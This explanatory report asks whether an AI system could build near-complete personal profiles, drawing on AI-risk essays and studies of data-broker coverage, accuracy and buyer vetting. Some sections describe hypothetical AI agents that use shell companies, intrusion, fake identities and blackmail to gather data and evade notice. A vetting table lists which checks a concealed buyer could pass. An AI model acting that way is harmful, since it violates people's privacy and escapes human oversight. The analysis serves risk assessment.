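# Could an AI system build near-complete personal profiles by buying or stealing data?

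## What a near-complete profile is, and why the question arises

A personal profile is the set of all records about one person, joined under that person's identity. Much of the raw material is already for sale. Data brokers are companies that collect data on people who are not their customers and sell or license it. They use mobile apps, cookies and other sources to compile dossiers on millions of Americans (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). Other records stay with the hospitals, banks and phone networks that made them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *AI and Spying* that surveillance has changed in recent decades from manual and individual to bulk and mass.

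Some writers on AI risk have imagined a further step, in which a capable AI agent gathers nearly everything on record about a person or a whole population. The agent buys the data through companies it controls, or steals it by breaking into computer systems (intrusion) and copying the data out (exfiltration). An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads the state of a task and picks an action, such as a web search, an email or a piece of code. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next one. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that works this way on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to, much as a good employee would.

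### The scenario in writing on AI risk

The most direct statement comes from *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong from the days when Google's chatbot still bore the name Bard. Its technical core is a point about databases. A name, phone number, email address or device number can act as a "foreign key", a value in one table that points to a row in another. Suppose a shop files purchases under an email address, an app holds the same address next to a phone number, and a third company files movements under that phone number. Anyone with all three tables can line them up and read off where the shopper sleeps. Extend this to every table in existence and the result is a single store of everything on record about everyone. The essay's author hopes that no such "super-database" exists, but thinks that a superintelligent system could trivially create one, either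 through shell companies that broker deals with several large data providers or by hacking the data centres. (A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own; people often use one to hide who controls it.)

The essay makes that claim in one sentence and gives no evidence for it. The word "trivial" also depends heavily on the word "superintelligent". If a system is assumed to outdo everyone at everything, of course it can buy data, so the assumption settles the interesting question in advance.

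*Memetic Judo #2*, a 2023 LessWrong post, is more useful here because it assumes less. It answers people who see no danger in an AI without a body by listing things such a system could do. The system it describes matches a human expert in programming, law, psychology, hacking and other desk work, processes data at superhuman speed, and can copy itself. The author deliberately leaves out superintelligence. The list includes social, psychological and medical profiling on an unprecedented scale, using data from crawled social media and from hacked databases and devices. It also includes fake identities, blackmail, and puppet companies that are newly founded, entirely fictitious or hijacked.

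The post gives two purposes for the puppet companies: to hide suspicious activity behind a public front, and to obtain an existing firm's resources, credentials and workers. It does not list buying personal data as a purpose. So only the essay on privacy combines the two parts of the scenario, buying data through a front company and stealing it.

A list of options also does not show that any single one is realistic. *Memetic Judo #2* argues that doubting a particular entry is no problem as long as the reader accepts many of the others, because such an AI would have many options and would not need every one to be realistic. This is a fair reply to the claim that bodiless systems are harmless, but profiling by purchase or theft is closer to a series of required steps than a set of alternatives. The AI would have to find the data, obtain them, join them to the right person, pay for it all, and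 escape notice for long enough. It could steal the data instead of buying them, but it would still have to join them to the right person.

Older and better-known texts describe parts of the scenario but not the profiles. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, the sixth chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* includes hacking, social manipulation and economic productivity among the "superpowers" of an AI trying to take control. It mentions surveillance only as something that technology research might create. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and buying a mailing list requires far less than that.

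Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with only human-level ability would be dangerous if there were enough of them. They could earn money, infiltrate computer systems and recruit helpers by deception or blackmail. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He does not apply this estimate to profiling, but the United States has roughly 340 million inhabitants, so on his assumptions there would be something like one copy working full time for each American. Reading the records would not be the obstacle, though getting access to them might be. Amodei, who describes millions of fast copies, cautions that the response time of the physical world, or of the software they deal with, may hold them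 back. A sales department that takes days to reply would be one such limit.

Fiction tends to skip over how the data is collected. In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, an AI takeover story by a Polish economist, the AI announces in its manifesto that it has identified everyone involved in organised crime and passed their details to the authorities. It later monitors email to find rival laboratories. The story gives a vivid picture of what someone might do with complete records, but it doesn't help us judge whether anyone could obtain them.

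### What the profiles would be for

Writers expect such profiles to help with leverage, impersonation, tailored persuasion and the choice of targets. Star Tribune's *AI, huge hacks leave consumers facing a perfect storm of privacy perils* reports that national security experts fear foreign spy agencies will use officials' debts and embarrassing secrets to recruit or blackmail them. Impersonation is already a criminal trade, and OODA Loop's *AI, huge hacks leave consumers facing perfect storm of privacy perils* describes messages and voice calls, built from leaked data, that appear to come from relatives, co-workers, banks or government offices. On persuasion, *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* argues that more data about a person allows a better simulation of that person, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Amodei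 counts personalised propaganda, kept up over years, among the tools of future autocracies. *Memetic Judo #2* suggests that profiles would also help in choosing targets, for instance by identifying the people most vulnerable to harassment or pressure.

How well any of this would work is disputed, and part of the dispute affects how much data a collector would need. A commenter on the privacy essay, who had worked for several years on machine learning for advertising, replied that most people fall into behavioural groups, so a strategy fitted to the group will work on the individual. Another commenter distinguished a model of one particular person from a generic model of human behaviour, which a system could learn from the many people who do not guard their data. If they are right, mass persuasion may not require near-complete profiles, but blackmail and impersonation do require facts about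 the particular victim.

### Why the question is live in 2026

In February 2026 the subject moved from forums to front-page news because of a contract dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) noted that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He added that powerful AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and at massive scale. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) extended the concern to anyone with access to the tools. Two civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), warned a federal appeals court about the danger of applying AI to immense sensitive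 datasets, and Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, urged Congress to close the loophole that allows purchases from data brokers.

These warnings are about a buyer who can get the data legally. They support the claim that AI changes what someone can do with data they already hold. The Argument explains this well. Until now, the ability to collect data has largely exceeded the ability to interpret it, and AI closes that gap. The dispute reveals little about whether a concealed buyer or an intruder could get the data in the first place.

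A small experiment has the same limit. In August 2006 AOL Research put online more than 20 million search queries from about 650,000 users. *The frightening future (i.e. present) of AI surveillance*, a LessWrong post, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to infer things about the people behind those queries. The agent did not have to steal the data, because AOL had already published it. Its inference about one user touched on religion and sexuality but depended on a handful of queries, and the author concedes that without them the same history would fit a different reading. This is attribute inference, which means guessing an unrecorded fact from recorded ones. It differs from re-identification, which means finding the real person behind data that carry no name. A collector with nameless search histories would need re-identification before adding any of them to a profile.

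### Ten data classes and three requirements

A usable definition of a near-complete profile must list its contents. Phrases such as "a comprehensive picture" or "literally all your information" cannot be tested, because they do not specify what would count as a gap. The table divides a person's records into ten data classes and sets a minimum entry and a maximum age for each.

| Data class | Minimum entry | Oldest acceptable state |
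|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, date of birth, an official identifying number | One year |
| Address history | Present home, and earlier homes over ten years | Three months |
| Family | Partner, children, parents, others in the household | One year |
| Finances | Income, main accounts, debts | Three months |
| Work | Employer and post, with earlier jobs | Three months |
| Health | Diagnoses, medicines, recent treatment | One year |
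| Location | Places of regular stay, with times | One month |
| Purchases | Most spending, by seller and kind of goods | One month |
| Browsing | Searches made and sites visited | One month |
| Communications | Regular contacts, and the content of messages | One month |

Each entry must be present as a record rather than a guess, correct (which includes belonging to the right person), and no older than the limit in the last column. If someone has no job or no children, a correct entry records that. A profile is near-complete when at least nine of the ten classes meet all three requirements. The threshold of nine and the age limits are conventions, and others could defend different ones. The threshold allows for one class that is hard to get. A profile missing only the content of messages still qualifies, but one that also lacks medical records does not. Brokers sell some classes far more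 freely than others, so the answer depends heavily on which ones are hard to get.

A file can have an entry for every class and still fall far short of a near-complete profile, because the definition sets three requirements for each of ten classes, which makes thirty conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that a collector meets each condition 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A class then passes with probability *p* = 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The chance that at least nine classes pass is *p*¹⁰ + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*), or about 0.20, so the collector would have near-complete profiles of about one person in five. At 97 per cent per condition the figure is about 78 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about 97 per cent. Real errors cluster, since a person with a common name and five addresses in six years is likely to cause problems in several classes at once. The failures would therefore fall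 on fewer people, and the true share in the first case would be higher than a fifth.

### Three scopes

Scope is the number of people profiled, and it affects both the kind and the amount of work involved. A collector profiling one chosen person can spend weeks on the task and resolve contradictions one by one. It is easy to find somebody whose life is thoroughly documented, but a chosen target, such as a particular judge or engineer, may have left few traces or taken care to remove them.

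A chosen group of about 100,000 might be the staff of a large ministry or the holders of a professional licence. Human investigators cannot practically give individual attention to each member of a group this size, though a large number of AI agents perhaps could. Someone also has to establish who belongs to the group, which is not a problem when the target is one person. If the collector attaches records to the wrong person in 1% of cases, 1,000 members have a stranger's data in their profiles.

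Across the United States, the same error rate would spoil about 3.4 million profiles. A collector profiling a whole country also cannot leave out people who are hard to find, such as infants, people who pay in cash and people who have never owned a smartphone. For a group or a country, the share of members whose profiles are near-complete is a much better measure of the collector's success than the number of names in the database.

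### Direction, autonomy and resistance

Discussions of the scenario often conflate questions that have different answers. One is whether an AI system could build the profiles under human direction, with people choosing the targets, signing the contracts, opening the bank account and repairing whatever breaks. Another is whether it could do so alone, from initial goal to finished profile, with no person knowingly in charge. The system still counts as acting alone if people help it unwittingly, such as a broker's salesman who answers its email or the remote workers in *Memetic Judo #2* who don't know that their employer is an AI.

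Success also depends on whether anybody would stop the system. Sellers and banks carry out customer vetting, which means checking who a customer is and what a purchase is for. Security teams look for intruders, and AI developers can watch how customers use their models. Depending on how closely these people pay attention, a system capable of every step might fail, or a quite clumsy one might succeed.

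The warnings of 2026 concern a government that directs the work itself and buys data lawfully, so they barely address autonomy or resistance. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* takes autonomy for granted because it assumes a superintelligence. *Memetic Judo #2* does address resistance, and argues that if a hostile system of expert human ability reached the internet and was not contained at once, this should count as a total strategic loss. The post labels this a personal opinion and gives no evidence on how often sellers turn customers away or how quickly companies notice that someone is copying their files.

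## Which personal data are for sale, which are only held, and how accurate they are

A collector can fill a profile only with records that exist, and the holders of those records follow very different rules. Home addresses appear in property registers, voter files and many commercial databases. Clinics, insurers and pharmacies hold diagnoses and have a legal duty to protect them. A conversation at home leaves no record unless a device records it.

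### The ten classes by availability

The table covers the United States, where most of the trade takes place. A record is for sale "with names" if the buyer receives it attached to a named person. Other records for sale are attached only to a code, such as the advertising identifier that a phone gives to its apps. The fifth column lists records that their holders do not offer on the open market, so an outsider would normally have to break into a holder's systems to get them. An entry in either sales column means that some company offers the data, but that company might not sell to a buyer with something to hide.

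| Data class | Main holders | For sale with names | For sale only without names | Held, not openly sold | No record exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | State agencies, credit bureaus, brokers | Name, date of birth | – | Official number | – |
| Address history | Property and voter registers, credit bureaus, brokers | Present and past homes | – | Addresses under court protection | Informal lodging |
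| Family | Civil registers, people-search sites, brokers | Relatives, household make-up | – | Most records of children | Unregistered relationships |
| Finances | Banks, tax offices, credit bureaus | Estimated income and net worth | Card and account transactions | Balances, tax returns, full credit files | Cash savings |
| Work | Employers, payroll firms, brokers | Occupation, often employer | – | Pay and personnel records | Undeclared work |
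| Health | Clinics, insurers, pharmacies | Suspected conditions (brokers' guesses) | Prescriptions, insurance claims | Diagnoses, treatment | Untreated illness |
| Location | Phone networks, apps, carmakers | Little beyond the home | Movements of phones | Phone networks' logs | Trips without a device |
| Purchases | Shops, card companies, loyalty schemes | Kinds of goods, some loyalty data | Card transactions | Itemised accounts at each shop | Cash purchases |
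| Browsing | Search engines, websites, internet providers | Little | Visits that trackers log | Search histories | – |
| Communications | Phone networks, email and messaging firms | – | Almost nothing | Contacts, stored messages | Speech, most phone calls |

The two sales columns are based mainly on brokers' own advertising. *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on U.S. Individuals* (Sherman, 2021) reviewed the public marketing of ten large brokers. All ten advertised data on millions of Americans, often with thousands of details per person.

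Several rows include data that companies hold but won't sell to just anyone. *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022) quotes marketing material in which the credit bureau Experian offers to validate and correct patients' Social Security numbers, the nearest thing Americans have to a national identity number. Experian offers this service to hospitals, but marketers cannot order a list of the numbers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law of 1970, restricts who may obtain a credit report and for what purpose, so marketers get an income range or a net-worth bracket instead. The credit bureau Equifax receives pay records directly from employers and covers most of the American workforce, according to *Data Brokers Part 1*, an essay on the industry. Equifax sells these records for purposes such as lending decisions and background checks.

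Advertising is most misleading for health data. The same essay lists diabetes, cholesterol, disability and prescription behaviour among the indicators in the catalogue of Acxiom, one of the largest brokers. These indicators are often guesses based on shopping and survey answers. The federal medical privacy law covers doctors and insurers, and it lets them share records once they have removed the names. So a buyer can get a named person with a suspected illness, or a real prescription with no name on it. Neither meets the definition of a near-complete profile, which requires a record linked to the right person.

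On this reading, someone who buys named data may be able to meet the minimum entry for address history, family and work, and for identity if they can get the official number. A near-complete profile allows only one gap. Communications are not for sale at all, so they are that gap, and named diagnoses would be a second. Buying data is therefore not enough unless the collector can also identify the people in data sold without names.

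### How the records reach brokers

Public records are the oldest source. Voter rolls, property deeds and many licences are open to inspection in much of the United States, and people-search sites copy them into pages that anyone can read free or for a small fee. Sherman looked up senior military officers on several of these sites and found what appeared to be their phone numbers and addresses. In IT Brew's *State-run healthcare exchanges selling data is latest expansion of threat surface*, the head of a company that removes people's details from broker sites says that state motor-vehicle agencies have sold data for years.

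Shops supply data on what people buy. The marketing company Epsilon says it runs the largest cooperative database in the country and that more than 3,000 companies contribute to it. Each week over 250 brands upload what their customers bought, when, where and for how much. Loyalty cards link these purchases to individuals, because shoppers give a phone number or email address at the till.

Phones and cars send out data about their owners through software the owners rarely notice. An app developer may include a data company's ready-made component, which then sends the phone's movements to that company. Texas sued a subsidiary of the insurer Allstate over driving data it had allegedly gathered this way from millions of people, though a court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed 25 car brands in 2023 and reported that 84 per cent shared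 data with outside companies, including data brokers.

Advertising exchanges leak personal data as a side effect of how they work. When someone opens a page or app that carries advertisements, the exchange auctions the ad space while the page loads. To help bidders decide how much to bid, it sends them the device's advertising identifier, its IP address and often its location. Every bidder receives this data, including those that lose the auction. Tracking code on ordinary websites also collects data, even where people disclose sensitive information. A Bloomberg investigation, reported by IT Brew, found advertising trackers on almost all of the 20 state-run exchanges where Americans buy health insurance.

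Google and Meta, by contrast, hold some of the richest records, but Consumer Reports observes in *Who Shares Your Information With Facebook* that such companies tend to keep what they collect and "rent" it. Advertisers pay to reach certain people without receiving their files. These companies take in data much more readily than they release it, so the table lists search histories as held but not openly sold.

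Brokers also buy from each other. When Sherman looked at Oracle's data marketplace, it offered material from more than 74 other providers, including Acxiom. *Data Brokers Part 1* says that most small brokers and people-search sites license their records from the same few large aggregators, so when someone has their file deleted from a reseller, the reseller gets it again from the source. Errors pass between brokers in the same way, and Stanford HAI's *Companies that buy and sell your data are not following California's strict privacy laws* says they spread quickly and persist long after someone has spotted them. A collector therefore can't reliably check an address by comparing brokers, because four that agree may all have copied it from a fifth.

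### Identity graphs

These sources identify people differently. The shop has a phone number, the app has an advertising identifier, and the county clerk has a name and a plot of land. An identity graph is a commercial table that links these identifiers, which is the "foreign key" idea from the LessWrong essay on privacy.

*Data Brokers Part 1* describes how LiveRamp, one of the large graph companies, builds its table. Suppose a woman logs in to a website that carries LiveRamp's tracking tag. The tag sends LiveRamp her browser's cookie (a small file that identifies the browser on later visits) and a hash of her email address. A hash scrambles the address in a fixed way, so the same address always produces the same string and two companies can compare customers without showing each other the addresses. LiveRamp records that the cookie and the hash belong together. Later her grocer sends in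 the email address and phone number from her loyalty account. The email matches, so LiveRamp adds the phone number to the same entry and can then add anything filed under that number. After years of such matches, one persistent code links her browser, email, phone and shopping.

TransUnion, a credit bureau with its own identity graph, claims that its identifiers stay linked to the right person 99.5 per cent of the time. Experian's *How accurate third-party data leads the way for advertisers* advertises top rankings from an industry body, of which Experian is a member, for its links between hashed emails and postal addresses. Both are marketing claims. Identity graphs can link data to the wrong person when families share tablets or phone companies reissue old numbers.

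A customer also does not always receive the data table itself. Companies often combine their files in a clean room, a controlled computing environment that compares the two sets and returns only an answer, such as a score or a yes or no, so neither side sees the other's raw records. That answer may be all an insurer needs, but a clean room is much less useful to a collector who wants to keep the records.

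### How many people the files cover

The totals below are large brokers' own published claims, most of which Sherman collected in 2021. TransUnion's figure and Acxiom's American total come from *Data Brokers Part 1*.

| Company | What it claims to cover |
|---|---|
| Acxiom | 2.5 billion people in over 62 countries, about 260 million of them Americans |
| Experian | 95 per cent of the US population, with data on 300 million consumers |
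| TransUnion | 98 per cent of the US population in its identity graph |
| LexisNexis | 283 million active US consumer profiles |
| Epsilon | 250 million US consumers, with over 7,000 details on each |
| CoreLogic | More than 99.99 per cent of US properties |
| Nielsen | Purchase histories from over 90 million households |

Some of these totals exceed census figures. The United States had about 260 million adults in 2021, so Experian's 300 million consumers must include many children, dead people or duplicates. Acxiom is said to sort its 260 million Americans into 162 million households, but the country has roughly 130 million. A broker's count rises each time it fails to recognize that two records describe the same person.

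Until October 2018, Facebook let advertisers choose audiences by attributes that came from data brokers, and showed the approximate size of each audience. *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) used these sizes to measure the brokers' coverage independently. It compared the number of users who had at least one broker attribute with the total number advertisers could reach. In the United States, 190 million of 210 million users, or 90.5 per cent, had at least one. Acxiom alone covered 76.2 per cent and Experian 66.7 per cent. These are lower bounds, because a broker may hold a file that Facebook failed to match to an account.

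The claim of near-universal coverage is roughly right for adults if it means that some broker has at least one attribute for most of them, which is a very low bar. Coverage varied with the kind of fact. Brokers had entries on purchase behaviour for 86.7 per cent of American users and on income for 76.9 per cent, but on investments for only 40 per cent and on travel for 26.1 per cent. When the same team later examined 183 volunteers, about 61 per cent had any broker attributes and the median number was four, although a software fault early in the study may have caused it to miss some.

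Brokers' coverage looks even patchier when one person asks them for their data. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) set out to ask all 543 brokers on California's official register what they held about one of the researchers, who had lived in the state since 2021. After removing duplicates and other unusable entries, they sent 454 requests. Only 57 per cent of the brokers replied, and most of those held nothing on the researcher. One person is a tiny sample, and the brokers that didn't reply may well have held more. Still, the result suggests that many brokers have narrow files and that a few big ones provide most of the coverage.

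Nobody has a full list of sellers either. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,024 distinct brokers from state registers and from lists kept by companies that remove people's data for a fee. Of the brokers on the removal companies' lists, 71.7 per cent appeared on no state register. Most brokers that do register in California ignore the disclosures the law requires, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI*.

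### How often the entries are right

The best-known test of accuracy is *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019). It covers 19 brokers and more than 90 of the audiences they sell, such as "males 25–35" or "interested in travel". The researchers compared the age, sex and interests stated by members of an Australian survey company's panel with what brokers had attached to the same people's browser cookies.

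Brokers were often wrong about basic facts. In the test of male audiences, 14 brokers identified gender correctly 42.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. The best broker reached 62.7 per cent and the worst 25.7. For men aged 25 to 54, average accuracy was 24.4 per cent, slightly below those men's 26.5 per cent share of internet users. Brokers identified age alone somewhat better than chance. Gender was correct 37.2 per cent of the time for homes with children and 51.4 per cent for homes without, a difference Neumann and colleagues attributed partly to several people using one device.

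Broker files that start from a name and a postal address should be more accurate than this. Here the brokers were guessing age and sex from visited websites, and a cookie is an unreliable way to identify a person.

Kaplan and colleagues tested such a file against North Carolina's public voter roll, which includes birth dates. They gave Experian the names and home addresses of 35,720 registered voters, with equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic voters, and bought the ages it had on file. Experian returned a confident match to the individual, with an age that was marked as exact and was correct to within a year, for 64 per cent of white voters, 59 per cent of Black voters, 55 per cent of Asian voters and 51 per cent of Hispanic voters. Accepting ages that Experian marked as estimates raised the figures to 71 per cent for white voters and 62 per cent for Hispanic voters.

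This test was very easy. The researchers supplied each person's correct name and current address. The missing fact never changes, and the state publishes it. Everyone in the sample had registered to vote, so each person had at least one official record. Even so, one broker failed to supply the fact for roughly a third of the white voters and half of the Hispanic ones. A second or third broker would presumably fill some of the gaps, but nobody has measured how many.

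Venkatadri and colleagues also tested a wider range of facts by showing people what brokers had recorded about them. They ran a separate advertisement for each of 507 broker attributes. Facebook showed each advertisement only to users listed as having that attribute, and a browser extension on the volunteers' computers recorded which advertisements they received. In total, the 183 volunteers rated 1,432 attributes listed for them. They called 40.6 per cent completely accurate and 40.5 per cent not at all accurate, with the rest in between.

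| Kind of attribute | Ratings | Not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase behaviour | 541 | 26.1% |
| Spending methods | 141 | 35.5% |
| Home ownership, type and value | 111 | 42.3% |
| Income, net worth, liquid assets | 53 | 47.2% |
| Investments | 50 | 56.0% |
| Vehicles | 252 | 60.7% |
| Employer's size and industry | 48 | 66.7% |

Purchase data were the most accurate, probably because loyalty cards record purchases directly. Work data were the least accurate, although the sample is small, and one unemployed student was listed as a top executive. Outdated information explained only some of the errors, since volunteers thought that just 24 per cent of the attributes they rated less than completely accurate had probably fitted them better in the past. Most volunteers (82.4 per cent) were under 45, and brokers know less about young people, so an older group would likely have given higher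 accuracy ratings. Facebook may have caused some errors by matching a broker's file to the wrong account, but it matched them by phone number and email address, and Venkatadri and colleagues think such mismatches were rare.

About 40 per cent of the median volunteer's entries were wrong, and more than nine in ten of those with a file had at least one wrong entry. This differed from the expected all-or-nothing pattern, in which a few people would have a stranger's file. Some errors do concentrate on people who have common names and move often, but a large share seems to be spread across nearly everybody, which is worse for a collector who wants many complete profiles.

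Newer work tests different things but does not contradict these findings. In one study, He and colleagues paid for data-removal subscriptions for 71 people in the United States and asked them to check the broker records that the services had found. Only 41.1 per cent of the records were about the right person. Much of that error came from the services' searches rather than the brokers, so the figure is a better guide to the risk of searching by name than to the accuracy of any one file. IAPP's *The truth about privacy* describes a federal order that made two people-search companies pay $5.8 million in a case that centred on their claims about accuracy.

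Location data are the main exception to the inaccuracy of personal data for sale. Neumann told The Record that advertising audiences based on cookies are "sometimes barely better than finding the right customers by random chance". According to the same article, location data are "scarily accurate" and have exposed a Catholic priest's private life and the sites of secret military bases. They are more accurate because phones measure their position, while labels such as "fitness enthusiast" are guesses. However, measured data are mostly sold without names.

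### Why advertisers can live with bad data

Given such error rates, it may seem strange that anyone pays. An advertiser, however, wants lift, which is the share of suitable people in a purchased audience divided by their share in the population:

lift = precision ÷ base rate

Neumann and colleagues also ran a real campaign for men aged 25 to 54 through six automated buying platforms, which add their own optimisation to the brokers' data. On average, 59 per cent of the advertisements reached such men and 41 per cent went to the wrong people. Random placement would have reached the target group 26.5 per cent of the time, so the lift was about 2.2. Neumann and colleagues thought that this improvement often did not justify the fee.

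AdExchanger's *Future marketing data accuracy trumps everything*, an opinion piece from inside the industry, gives the example of a mailing list of motorcycle enthusiasts on which only 15 per cent really love motorcycles. The list may still pay for itself, because each wasted letter costs only the postage. If, say, 3 per cent of adults are enthusiasts, a letter to someone on the list is five times as likely to reach one as a letter sent at random. But a collector who copied "motorcycle enthusiast" into the profile of everyone on the list would be wrong about 85 per cent of them.

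Even a highly accurate label may add little information. Brokers were right about an interest in sport 87.4 per cent of the time, but about 67 per cent of Australians are interested in sport, so someone with no data could assume that everyone is and be right about two-thirds of the time. Much of what brokers sell is also the wrong kind of information for a dossier. A buyer cannot tell where a person shops from the label "food enthusiast", or which bank they use from a net-worth bracket.

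A collector with one target has time to weed out false entries, but a collector targeting a group of 100,000 will have trouble even getting an accurate list of its members. Acxiom advertises data on 45.5 million current and former members of the US armed forces, but the country has fewer than 20 million living veterans and only a couple of million serving members. More than half of those records must be duplicates, or concern relatives, the dead or people who never served. Professional groups are also difficult to identify. Neumann and Tucker studied audiences of people who choose their company's computer systems in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the 'right' customers?* They found that an advertiser did better with a publisher's own demographic data, or just the subject of the web page, than with brokers' lists of such people.

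### Who is missing

Children are nearly absent from the commercial files. In the Facebook audit, coverage of 13-year-olds was 6.8 per cent in the United States and zero in the other six countries. Coverage rose sharply between the ages of 18 and 20, when people start to borrow, rent and sign contracts. Brokers may hold more data on minors than they passed to an advertising platform. Even so, under-18s are more than a fifth of the American population, so purchased profiles of the whole country would have a large gap.

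Data brokers are less likely to have profiles of poor people than of rich people. Acxiom covered at least 80 per cent of Facebook users in 64.3 per cent of all US counties, but in only 13.8 per cent of the poorest tenth of counties. In North Carolina, Experian had the correct age for 80 per cent of white voters over 57 and for 32 per cent of Hispanic voters under 26. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to five field tests and 15 brokers. Sapiezynski (2024), one of the five researchers, writes in a summary that better-off consumers are more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one.

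Kaplan and colleagues suspect that the cause is credit history. Several brokers began as credit bureaus, so they have little data to start from on someone who has never had a loan or a credit card. If they are right, recent migrants should also have thin records, because they arrive without a local credit history, seldom own property at first and cannot vote. None of these studies measured migrants separately. A person without a smartphone has no advertising identifier, so they are missing from the app and location data for sale. In *Algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2023) uses the title phrase for people whose data are missing or too poor for an algorithm to make a prediction.

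Governments can hold detailed records on people about whom data brokers know little. A child has school and vaccination records, a family on benefits has reported its income in detail, and a migrant has filled in long consular forms. The state sells hardly any of this data, so a collector would depend on theft to get it. By contrast, brokers cover the staff of a large ministry about as well as anyone, because they are employed adults with bank accounts and phones.

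### The United States, the European Union and Denmark

The American market for personal data is large partly because the country has no general federal privacy law. Separate federal laws protect credit reports and medical records, and more than twenty states have passed their own privacy laws, but companies can legally trade most other data. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating data brokers much like credit bureaus, but it withdrew the proposal five months later.

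Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and people can demand to see what it holds and have it deleted. Consent is one legal basis, but a company can also claim a "legitimate interest", so Kaplan and colleagues overstate the law when they write that it requires explicit consent from everyone affected. Regulators and courts still disagree about how far legitimate interest extends. In April 2017, before the law applied, the Facebook audit found broker data on 64.5 per cent of users in Germany and 56.3 per cent in France. Even then, advertisers could choose from only 60 broker attributes in Germany and 21 in France, compared with 507 in the United States. Data on Europeans are still on the market. Advertising auctions also run on European phones, and Sherman found that LexisNexis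 advertised records from dozens of countries, with electoral rolls and utility data among the sources.

Denmark, an EU member, has a small trade in personal data, but its state holds detailed records on residents. Facebook offered no broker attributes there. Since 1968 the state has given every resident a personal number, and the population register, the tax office, schools and hospitals all file records under it. The registers hold addresses, parents and children, income, employment and decades of hospital treatment, and they cover children and the poor as well as everyone else. A buyer would get much less in Denmark than in Ohio. An intruder who reached several of the registers could get current and largely correct entries for about half of the ten classes, and would hardly need an identity graph, because the records already share the personal number. The intruder would still lack browsing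 and messages, because mostly the same foreign platforms hold those for Danes as for other Europeans.

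## Whether a concealed buyer can purchase the data

A concealed buyer is one whose real controller or purpose the seller does not know. Brokers can refuse to sell data they advertise, so whether such a buyer succeeds depends on how the seller vets customers. In the United States, most sellers decide for themselves how much vetting to do.

Marketing brokers sell lists of thousands of names with addresses, income brackets and interests. Look-up services sell reports on one person at a time to landlords, lenders, insurers and private investigators, and these reports can include Social Security numbers, which marketing lists lack. Look-up services have more reason to check their customers, because federal law restricts part of what they sell. A collector who wants near-complete profiles would probably have to persuade both kinds of seller to supply the data.

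### What a seller may check

| Check | Meant to catch | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Buyers with no legal existence | A registered company with a hidden owner |
| Website and email domain | Fronts set up in a hurry | A front with a finished website |
| Phone or video call | Buyers who cannot explain their business | A buyer with a plausible story |
| Stated purpose, sample of the planned mailing | Fraud, harassment, unlawful use | A buyer whose false statement nobody follows up |
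| Payment details | Stolen cards, buyers who will not pay | Anyone who pays properly |
| Visit to the premises | Mailboxes presented as offices | A company with a real office |
| Licence conditions | Resale, uses outside the contract | A buyer who keeps the data private |

Licence conditions only take effect after the sale. Some list owners plant decoy names so that a letter to a decoy reveals an unauthorised mailing, but this doesn't detect a collector who only stores the list. Some brokers also require a non-disclosure agreement before they will describe their data, but this mainly protects the seller's secrets. None of these checks would by itself identify the beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls the company.

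### What a team at Duke University bought

The best evidence on how brokers vet buyers comes from a year-long Duke University project funded by the US Military Academy. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) tried to buy records on American soldiers and veterans without volunteering who they were. They first used a program to search 533 broker websites, listed in the official registers of Vermont and California, and found the word "veteran" 6,776 times. They then contacted 12 brokers from a newly registered US domain that had no website.

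In one study, three of 12 data brokers sold data to the researchers. The researchers later approached the same three from a .asia domain with a Singapore IP address, and all three sold to them again. The study identifies the brokers only by number.

| Seller and domain | Records | Price per record | Fields attached to each name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3, US | 5,000 | $0.20 | Home address, email, military branch or agency |
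| Broker 3, US (relatives and friends) | 5,000 | $0.20 | Home address, email |
| Broker 3, US | 15,000 | $0.22 | Home address, email, tick-boxes for 15 ailments |
| Broker 4, US | 5,000 | $0.125 | Home address, email, mobile number |
| Broker 6, US | 4,951 | $0.21 | Home address, email, age, income, net worth, credit rating, occupation, marital status, religion, politics |
| Broker 3, .asia | 5,000 | $0.32 | Home address, email, mobile number |
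| Broker 4, .asia | 5,000 | $0.12 | Home address, email, mobile number, age, marital status, home value, interest in gambling |
| Broker 6, .asia | 5,048 | $0.25 | Home address, email, age, net worth, credit rating, occupation, ages and sexes of children, religion, ethnicity |

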